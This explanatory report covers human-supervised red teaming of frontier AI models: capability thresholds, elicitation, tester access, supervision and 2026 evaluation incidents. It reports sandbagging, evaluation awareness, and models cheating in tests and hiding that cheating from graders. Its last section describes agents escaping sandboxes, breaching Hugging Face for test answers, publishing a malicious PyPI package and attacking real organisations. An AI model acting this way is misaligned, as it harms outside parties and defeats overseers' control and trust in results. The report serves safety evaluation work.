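# Human-supervised red teaming as a way to detect dangerous AI capabilities before thresholds are crossed

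## What is a red team looking for, and what counts as crossing a threshold?

A red team is a group of people who search a system for its worst capabilities, misuses and failures by acting like an adversary or a demanding expert. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and governments use red teams to learn whether a new model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Software, including other AI models, now does much of the probing, but the work still counts as human-supervised red teaming if people plan it, oversee it and judge the results.

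*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in Cold War exercises for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computing by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report the weak points. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same job.

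AI developers took up red teaming in about 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out that November, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point, and in 2023 Anthropic had biosecurity experts probe its models. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers several months with successive snapshots of GPT-4o before launching it.

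Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost something when it moved from the military to AI. A military red team questioned a plan before anyone acted on it, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in an already built model. That difference in timing matters a good deal for dangerous capabilities.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Developers use "red teaming" to mean two kinds of testing. In capability red teaming, testers find out what a model can do at its best, usually with its protections switched off. In safeguard red teaming, they try to defeat those protections, which include trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

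In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led capability tests against a hardened web browser and operating system, in which the model found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. This refusal rate doesn't measure hacking ability, since a model that couldn't hack at all could have scored the same.

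A model that refuses harmful requests may still be dangerous. About one in twelve of those test requests got past Astra's refusals, and an attacker can try more than once. Other safeguards back up the refusals, but they can fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could remove the refusals. OpenAI also lists the danger that a capable model takes unauthorised actions itself, without any malicious user.

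Anthropic kept the two separate when handling its mid-2026 models. It judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company still put the companion model, Fable 5, on general sale, with almost all biology queries blocked at launch. The block limited what customers could get from the model without removing its underlying ability.

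Capability testers prefer a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses the questions, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's best performance.

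### Benchmarks, uplift trials and red teams

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. It is easy to repeat and lets anyone compare models. The Astra tests showed its limits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Once a model gets everything right, the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Each task still began with a flaw that somebody had already found, whereas security people worry most about zero-days, flaws unknown to those who maintain the software. During the run, Astra came across and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

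A red team can follow a lead by choosing each question based on the last answer and switching targets when needed. Its members can also judge whether a plausible-looking protocol would actually work in a laboratory. However, the result depends on who took part and how long they had, and a different team might not reproduce it.

Neither method measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure that with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. If 30% of novices finish a task with the model and 25% finish it with only a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points. A virologist can tell whether the model's answers are correct, but she knows what to ask and can spot mistakes, so her results don't show how well a novice would do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit evaluation group,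 reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench.

Under OpenAI's policy, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign, but not proof, that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether to ask for more evidence from "deep dives", which include red teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and outside assessments. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the dangerous level and recommend no further testing, so human experts may never test it.

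### How two companies word the line

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add protections, restrict use or stop. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which had such thresholds. Most thresholds are stated in words rather than as scores because they describe what someone could do in the real world with the model's help.

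OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user gives it "only a high level desired goal".

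Assessors have to interpret nearly every adjective in the condition. It doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to measure "hardened". The, second term matters because it helps separate this level from the lower one, High, which a model can reach by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Assessors must also decide whether an expert who picks the target and sets up the tools counts as human intervention. When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had crossed the line, the expert-led evidence it described concerned one browser and one operating system. Two systems amount to "many" only if they are treated as samples of a larger class. That is a fair inference, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, but a stricter reader could have required evidence from power grids or banks.

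The chemical and biological weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on people's expertise as well as a model's abilities. The company's system cards, the reports it publishes with each model on tests, risks and safeguards, call the lower threshold CB-1. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back their development, so that a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

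Anthropic explains more of its terms than OpenAI does, in footnotes. The "small number" of specialists is, for example, hundreds. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. "Otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. (OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a different baseline, the tools available in 2021.) The footnotes do not settle when a model "functionally substitutes" for a specialist, for example whether it must match her on a good day or throughout a project lasting years. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, found that Anthropic's negative CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on the model's failures of strategic judgement, ideation and technical guidance in red-teaming sessions. The verdict therefore depended largely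 on people's opinion of the model's work and their reading of the threshold's wording.

The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic's older policy set the upper biological threshold at substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", and the company revised the current version in May 2026. A test result from 2025 may therefore apply to a threshold that is no longer in the policy.

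OpenAI says its determinations rest on "holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out a different threshold, for automating AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Vagueness has some advantages, since a precise line gives developers an incentive to train or test to just below it, and a precise test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But it also means that two competent teams could see the same demonstrations and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

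### Red teaming as a detector

One way to judge red teaming is to treat it like a smoke alarm or a medical screening test. The model either has the capability or lacks it, and the team either reports it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The team reports it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The team reports nothing** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

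Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a dangerous capability when the model has it, or hits divided by hits plus misses. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of alarms that are right, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. In a hypothetical set of twenty models, four have a dangerous capability. A team that flags three of those four and two of the harmless sixteen has a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 60%. A team that flags all twenty has a sensitivity of 100% but a precision of 20%, and its results don't distinguish the dangerous models from the harmless ones.

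Screening in stages lowers sensitivity. If automated tests flag 90% of dangerous models and experts catch 90% of those flagged, the whole procedure catches 81%. Letting a committee call in the experts regardless of the test scores recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

A red team can miss a dangerous capability for several reasons. Its tests may have poor coverage, meaning that testers examined too few of the relevant ways to cause harm well enough to find a capability if it was there. Testers may also get less out of the model than they could have, which is called an elicitation gap. The model may perform below its ability, either by its own choice or because someone trained or told it to, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and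 colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The table is hard to fill in. Running the exploit can confirm a hit in cybersecurity, but a miss looks the same as a correct all-clear until later events or better testing distinguish them. Few models come near any one threshold, so there are also very few cases to count.

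In practice, testing can also end in the verdict "cannot rule out". Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests failed to exclude meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the same verdict on Astra. Adding safeguards in cases of doubt makes dangerous capabilities less likely to be missed, but it also produces more false alarms, and the resulting filters can block legitimate researchers' ordinary questions. Anthropic cited both kinds of error in October 2024 when it dropped a prespecified list of tests, saying that such tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model has not crossed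 it.

### Before what?

A smoke alarm that goes off after the fire is no use, and "before a threshold is crossed" can refer to three different deadlines.

The most ambitious goal is to warn of a dangerous capability before it exists, which would give a developer time to build protections or change the training. But a red team can only test models that already exist, so it has to extrapolate from earlier models or partly trained snapshots. OpenAI partly allows for this by committing to start work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

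A later deadline falls before the company starts using the model internally, where staff and automated agents may work with it well before any customer does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI wrote this after agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

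The last deadline is before release, and a team can meet it after missing the others. OpenAI raised its alarm over Astra before the public had access to the model but after internal work with it had begun, and then had to pause the activities that didn't meet its new security controls. Under OpenAI's own rule, a Critical capability requires safeguards during development, so finding one just before release is too late.

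Whether testing before release is early enough depends on the danger. A model that can explain how to make a weapon causes harm only if someone asks it and then makes the weapon. Release greatly increases the number of people who can ask, so it is the natural deadline for catching most of that risk. A model that can break into computers unaided needs only a network connection to cause harm, and it may have one while the red team is still testing it.

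## Who is on the team, what access do they get, and how does a test run?

Red teamers usually plan an exercise backwards from a harm. The developer's staff and outside experts first write a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would have to take, and where a model could help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, explains how planners then look for a bottleneck, a step that currently stops most people who try. If experts think novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, the test should show whether the model can make up for that. If planners choose the wrong bottleneck, the model can pass the test and still be dangerous, because it may help with a step that nobody tested.

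OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company designs these campaigns. Planners start by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" and recruit people based on the answer. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, it cared more about experience with misinformation and biased images. Company staff usually choose the first topics because they have seen early test results and know what they trained the model to do better. Outsiders can add topics later, but if nobody at the company has thought of a danger, the team may have no expert who would notice it.

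The recruits get a written brief that describes the model and its safeguards, names the risks to look at first, and explains how to use the interface and record results. An open-ended brief lets experts follow up whatever looks odd, which suits a model with new abilities. A structured brief fixes the topics, the imagined attackers and the format of the findings, so planners can compare results across testers.

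A model that can act by itself needs instructions too. OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise in July with live internet access. The testers told the AI agents which simulated networks they could attack but didn't explicitly say how they could use the internet, and some agents went outside the exercise. OpenAI has since promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and when to stop.

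### From the first prompt to the retest

Testers can script large numbers of prompts through an API, which lets other software connect to the model. They can also use the ordinary app to see what a customer would see, or a special feedback tool that can show several answers to one prompt side by side.

The testers' next steps depend on their brief. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to bring their own biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a helpful-only model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores were experts' guesses, which only an uplift trial could check.

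Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI used "red teaming" for expert tests of both abilities and safeguards. By November 2025, the company used the term only for stress tests of safeguards and called the panel's work "subject-matter expert probing". Its system cards may therefore describe capability red teaming under another name.

As they go, testers save each prompt with its answer, or the whole conversation, and add the type of risk, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. This is harder when they test agents, because the record also has to cover the tools the agent used and the other systems it called.

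Because two graders can disagree about whether the same conversation shows a problem, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, writes its scoring rules before testing starts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that the company's graders rate the request before they look at the answer, because the same request looks innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one. They then ask what the user would still have to supply to do harm. A user who gets an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only needs a target. The user's stated purpose also affects the rating. The same scanning tool counts as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target. For capability red teaming, this stated purpose matters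 less than what the user would still have to supply.

Careful grading can also remove a false alarm. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without the runs that used the shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

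The team then reports to the developer, which decides what to do. Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track the findings, rank them by risk, fix what they can and check that the fixes haven't caused new problems. Without those steps, they argue, the exercise is only for show. A developer can sometimes repair a weak refusal within days, but it can't patch a dangerous capability that way, so finding one late is a much bigger problem.

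Human testing is slow and expensive, so developers turn findings into tests that they can run again. When red teamers found ways to get forbidden images out of DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used another GPT-4 program to check that the system refused each one or rewrote it into something acceptable. After red teamers noticed that GPT-4 itself could encode and decode text, OpenAI built tests of whether it could write a disguised message that another model could read. More recently, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds on GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked. Tests like these can detect old problems that return but are much less useful for finding new ones.

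### Who does the testing, and what they may say

The developer's own staff know the most about the model and can test early versions that the company wouldn't share with outsiders. But they also work for a company with a launch date, and the Frontier Model Forum's report suggests some separation between the people who assess a model and the people who build it. With or without that separation, the public learns only what the company publishes.

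Hired specialists, such as Scale AI's testers or a panel of virologists, know their own field but only what the brief tells them about the model. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing and to keep confidential both the outputs of a non-public model and any work they produce using it. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

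Those terms most restrict publication of the most important tests, which use helpful-only models. OpenAI counts any model version it hasn't released by the proposed publication date as non-public. It doesn't release the helpful-only versions of its flagship models, so on a literal reading testers would need its approval to publish results from them even after the flagship model launches.

Nonprofit evaluators run their own tests on models from several companies, which lets them make comparisons that a single developer can't easily make. METR concentrates on what models can do by themselves, Apollo Research on deception, and SecureBio on biology. SecureBio asks developers for versions without filters or refusal training, and promises to tell readers which versions it had, for how long, and whether anyone paid. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business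 information, but SecureBio says they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's contract excerpts, which require written approval. But OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and SecureBio has published scores for helpful-only OpenAI models, so either OpenAI approved them or SecureBio has better terms.

Government institutes may have classified knowledge that companies and nonprofits lack. They have also seen safeguards in unusual detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic told UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, how their filters work and where they were known to be weak. An institute can't publish a finding that would reveal a secret, so outsiders may get its conclusion without the evidence.

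Red teamers can also be an open crowd, like the one at DEF CON in 2023, or people who hunt for flaws to win a prize. A crowd brings more people and more odd ideas than a hired team, and its members can usually talk about what they find in a public product unless the contest rules forbid it. But they mostly know only what they can see through the interface, and a developer couldn't safely give them a helpful-only model. Crowds are therefore better suited to testing safeguards than to finding dangerous capabilities.

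In a later report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Ahmad and colleagues expected this shortage to worsen because judging a stronger model's answers takes more knowledge.

### What testers can see and change

Someone who tests the public product can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a task could do it. Usage limits may also prevent them from collecting enough answers. The model has also already been released by the time they test it.

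A developer can switch off the filters, but the model may still refuse requests. This happened in April 2026, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week with OpenAI's biology filters off. SecureBio had three experts with PhDs spend a total of about 22 hours talking with the model. Two of them struggled to find the limits of its knowledge in the areas of virology they knew best because it refused so often.

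A helpful-only model removes that obstacle. SecureBio, which calls such models "railfree", had access to one when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to a limited group in June. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which the model had to get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The version intended for launch refused outright, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

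An early snapshot is a poor substitute for a helpful-only model, which has been through post-training, the later stage that makes a model useful to people. Ahmad and colleagues warned that early models without safeguards were hard to use and generally didn't show their full abilities because they hadn't had this training. In 2024 OpenAI didn't always have helpful-only versions to offer. It now supplies them to outside testers when they need one to answer a safety question, which is probably the most important change in its practice since the paper.

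Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether the model failed at a task, declined to do it or held back on purpose. METR and Apollo have had access to this reasoning in their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

The software around the model matters more than it did in 2024, when many testers still treated models as chatbots. An agent works through a "harness", the set of tools, memory and instructions that lets it carry out a long task. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding tool. It also wants their reports to state what claim they tested, what tools and budget they used, and how they checked that the result was valid.

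Some testers also want to retrain the model, because extra training can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reach. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment for such work, so OpenAI asked independent assessors to review its method and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure after their comments. Reviewers without that equipment can point out a missing test but can't run it themselves.

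Internal information helps testers decide where to look. They may learn which topics the developer removed from the training data, what instructions the developer gives the released model, or what the company's own tests found. Sometimes the developer offers only an assurance. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful to know, but METR could not check it.

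Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Broad facts about training data and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 |
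| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data; see the probabilities it gives to words | How the company ran its tests; technical settings | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Full internal reports; detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters when a dangerous answer is rare. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every thousand tries. A tester who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and after 1,000 tries the chance is still 37%. An attacker who can keep asking could eventually get it. With access to word probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, provided she knows which answer to look for.

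Testers with short deadlines tend to use the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software or rerun tests that failed. They find the obvious problems, but finding nothing dangerous is weak evidence that the model is safe. More time also reduces false alarms, because testers can try to reproduce a surprising result before they report it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More detailed information can make up for some of the lost time, but only if testers have time to read it.

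Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a leaked method for getting past the filters would help criminals. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model for an attack. A longer test may delay the launch, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, temporary accounts and controlled connections can contain most of the security risk, and that companies could offer AL2 today. They have less evidence to support their case for AL3. Researchers have uncovered hidden behaviour by examining the internals of open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed one.

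### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went through most of these steps in under three weeks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's summary became public on 2 December.

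The versions shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One had its biology filters turned off but kept its learned refusals. A railfree version had neither filters nor learned refusals, and others had the full safeguards that customers would get. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests, gave the model long agentic tasks, measured its refusals and had virologists question it manually. On a test of practical virology, the first version with filters off scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the 21.6% baseline for human experts. It scored lower on two other knowledge tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct increase in biological capability.

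With filters off, this model refused only 2.1% of requests on a harder form of the DNA-screening task, whereas earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the high-risk sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which lowers the direct risk but still gives the user advice that might work for a dangerous sequence. The fully protected versions all refused every request, so the filters would have stopped an ordinary customer. But a jailbreak can get past filters, and a developer may turn them off for trusted users, so SecureBio wanted the model's own refusals as a further layer of protection. OpenAI sent an updated version, which refused every request with the filters still off.

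SecureBio found this fault because it had the right version of the model. Filters would have hidden the fault in the customer versions, and a railfree model would not have revealed it, because nobody expects that model to refuse.

The repair is harder to judge because SecureBio retested it on the same benchmark. The result shows that the model now refuses those requests, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles requests of a different kind. SecureBio keeps part of each test private and gives developers only summary scores. This offers some protection against a company training its model to pass, but a narrow fix could still have passed.

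The 18 days from first access to final report included 15 working days, five fewer than the European norm. Twenty working days would have run until 20 November, three days after the launch. SecureBio had one working week to test the new versions, and OpenAI had a weekend and a Monday between the final report and the release. The 30 October findings were probably more useful than the final report, because OpenAI received them while it still had time to change the model.

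A schedule like this lets an experienced team run its existing tests, report a fault and check the repair. It is too short for a laboratory trial with novices and leaves little time to develop a new test and check that it works. SecureBio caught the weak refusals within five working days because it had built the benchmark before the model arrived and had results from earlier models for comparison. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a dangerous ability that no benchmark covered, SecureBio's virologists would have had to come across it in conversation with the model.

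## What do human supervisors do during a test, and what happens when supervision fails?

SecureBio's virologists steered their conversations with the model themselves. In a hacking test, the model may work alone for a day or more while the experts only watch, so the two kinds of test measure different things.

### How much the human does

People can take part in a capability test to three degrees. In an assisted test, an expert leads and asks the model for help, so the test measures how useful the model is to that expert. In a joint test, the expert and the model share the work, so the test measures what they can do together. In an autonomous test, the model gets a goal and some tools and works alone while experts watch, so the test measures its autonomy.

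A made-up example shows how much results can differ with and without an expert's help. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first four but only 10% of the time at the fifth. Alone, the model completes the break-in in about 8% of attempts. With an expert who always completes the fifth step, the pair succeeds in about 81%. If the same expert would have succeeded 70% of the time without the model, the model raises the expert's success rate by 11 percentage points.

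A tester who knew only one of those figures couldn't work out the others. The 8% doesn't show that the model lacks only one step, which a human attacker might supply in ten minutes. The 81% is less alarming once one knows how skilled the expert was. *Declare and Justify* (2024) therefore treats the ability to assist people as a separate capability.

Testers learn the most when a model succeeds on its own, since it can presumably do the same thing for a user who asks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on the model's capability, but warns that it's unclear how well the capability would carry over to a different setting.

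*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers specify the kind of user they have in mind, what that user already has, and which steps still require a human. The same model poses a different risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert or a state. A report that "the model did everything except choose the target" is therefore more useful than a pass or a fail.

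### Why OpenAI's experts had to keep their ideas to themselves

In 2026, experts assessed Astra's hacking ability for OpenAI in what the company calls "expert-led" assessments. The model had to do the hacking, and the experts could supervise only for safety and validation, without supplying ideas.

The rule fits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is about what a model can do with little or no human help. An experienced hacker would find it hard to watch without helping, and even a remark like "that crash looks promising" would show the model which of many leads to follow. If the model then succeeded, nobody could tell how much the hacker had contributed, so the rule guards against false alarms about what the model can do alone.

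Validating a model's work without helping it is harder than it sounds, because validation is also feedback. Telling the model that its exploit failed reveals only what an attacker would learn by trying it, but explaining why it failed gives the model an idea. Supervisors can also influence the result by choosing the target and when to end a run, so outsiders need a record of those decisions as well as of every message.

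The rule makes a test more likely to miss a dangerous capability, because real attackers can help the model as much as they like. In the example above, an autonomous test would measure 8% when a skilled attacker with the model could reach 81%. This risk didn't affect the verdict on Astra, which met the threshold anyway, and a success under a strict rule is stronger evidence of autonomy. But if a model fails under the same rule, its developer still needs a joint test before concluding that the model would add little to a skilled attacker's abilities.

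### The supervisor's duties

A supervisor must first decide which systems the model may attack and what it may do to them. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state these limits in each prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The statement "You do not have internet access" is false if someone has left a connection open, and it gives the model a reason to treat any real website it reaches as part of the exercise.

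Before every evaluation, Anthropic wants testers to verify the settings of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the model works, and to have the model try to break out. This attempt should take place without internet access, under close human supervision, and with instructions to stop and report if the model succeeds.

Someone also has to confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't solve a problem as intended will often look for another way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with each other on an improvised message board.

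Nobody can read along with thousands of runs, so software does most of the live watching. Anthropic has built a program that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because they are full of behaviour that would set off alarms anywhere else. Irregular, a security firm that runs such tests for AI developers, had this problem with its own monitoring. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate moves, while actions that were really out of bounds occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically has two or three days to run a set of evaluations.

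If the monitor raises an alarm, the person who receives it must have the authority to stop the run and be willing to use it.

Supervisors also check that a finding is real, which in cybersecurity means rerunning the exploit and reading how the model arrived at it. Models often cheat, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their outputs to hide their cheating from automated graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A score based on stolen answers may still be a valid warning about a different skill if stealing them took serious hacking.

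After the run, people read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to find what live monitoring missed. They must also tell anyone affected. When Astra used two previously unknown software flaws during a benchmark, OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. If a model has broken into someone's computers, the owner needs to know quickly to change passwords and look for damage.

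### When tests reached real systems

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that models under cyber evaluation had acted against real people or organisations.

| Tester | Who was affected | When it happened | How the tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus account holders on other services | 11–13 July (Hugging Face breach) | Internal security alert on 19 July, linked to the breach on 20 July | 9 days |
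| Anthropic, first three cases | Three organisations | From April | Transcript review on 23–24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Outside organisations | January | Further transcript search in August | About 7 months |
| UK AISI | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | 25–28 July | Alert about network traffic on 28 July | Up to 3 days |

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, without the usual filters, in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied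 some private data. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

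OpenAI had received much earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the package service, and the next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI patched the flaws it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Monitoring had detected the suspicious activity, but the responders treated the problem as a set of security holes to close. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

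OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, all in test environments from Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic notified its partner and the organisations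 on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

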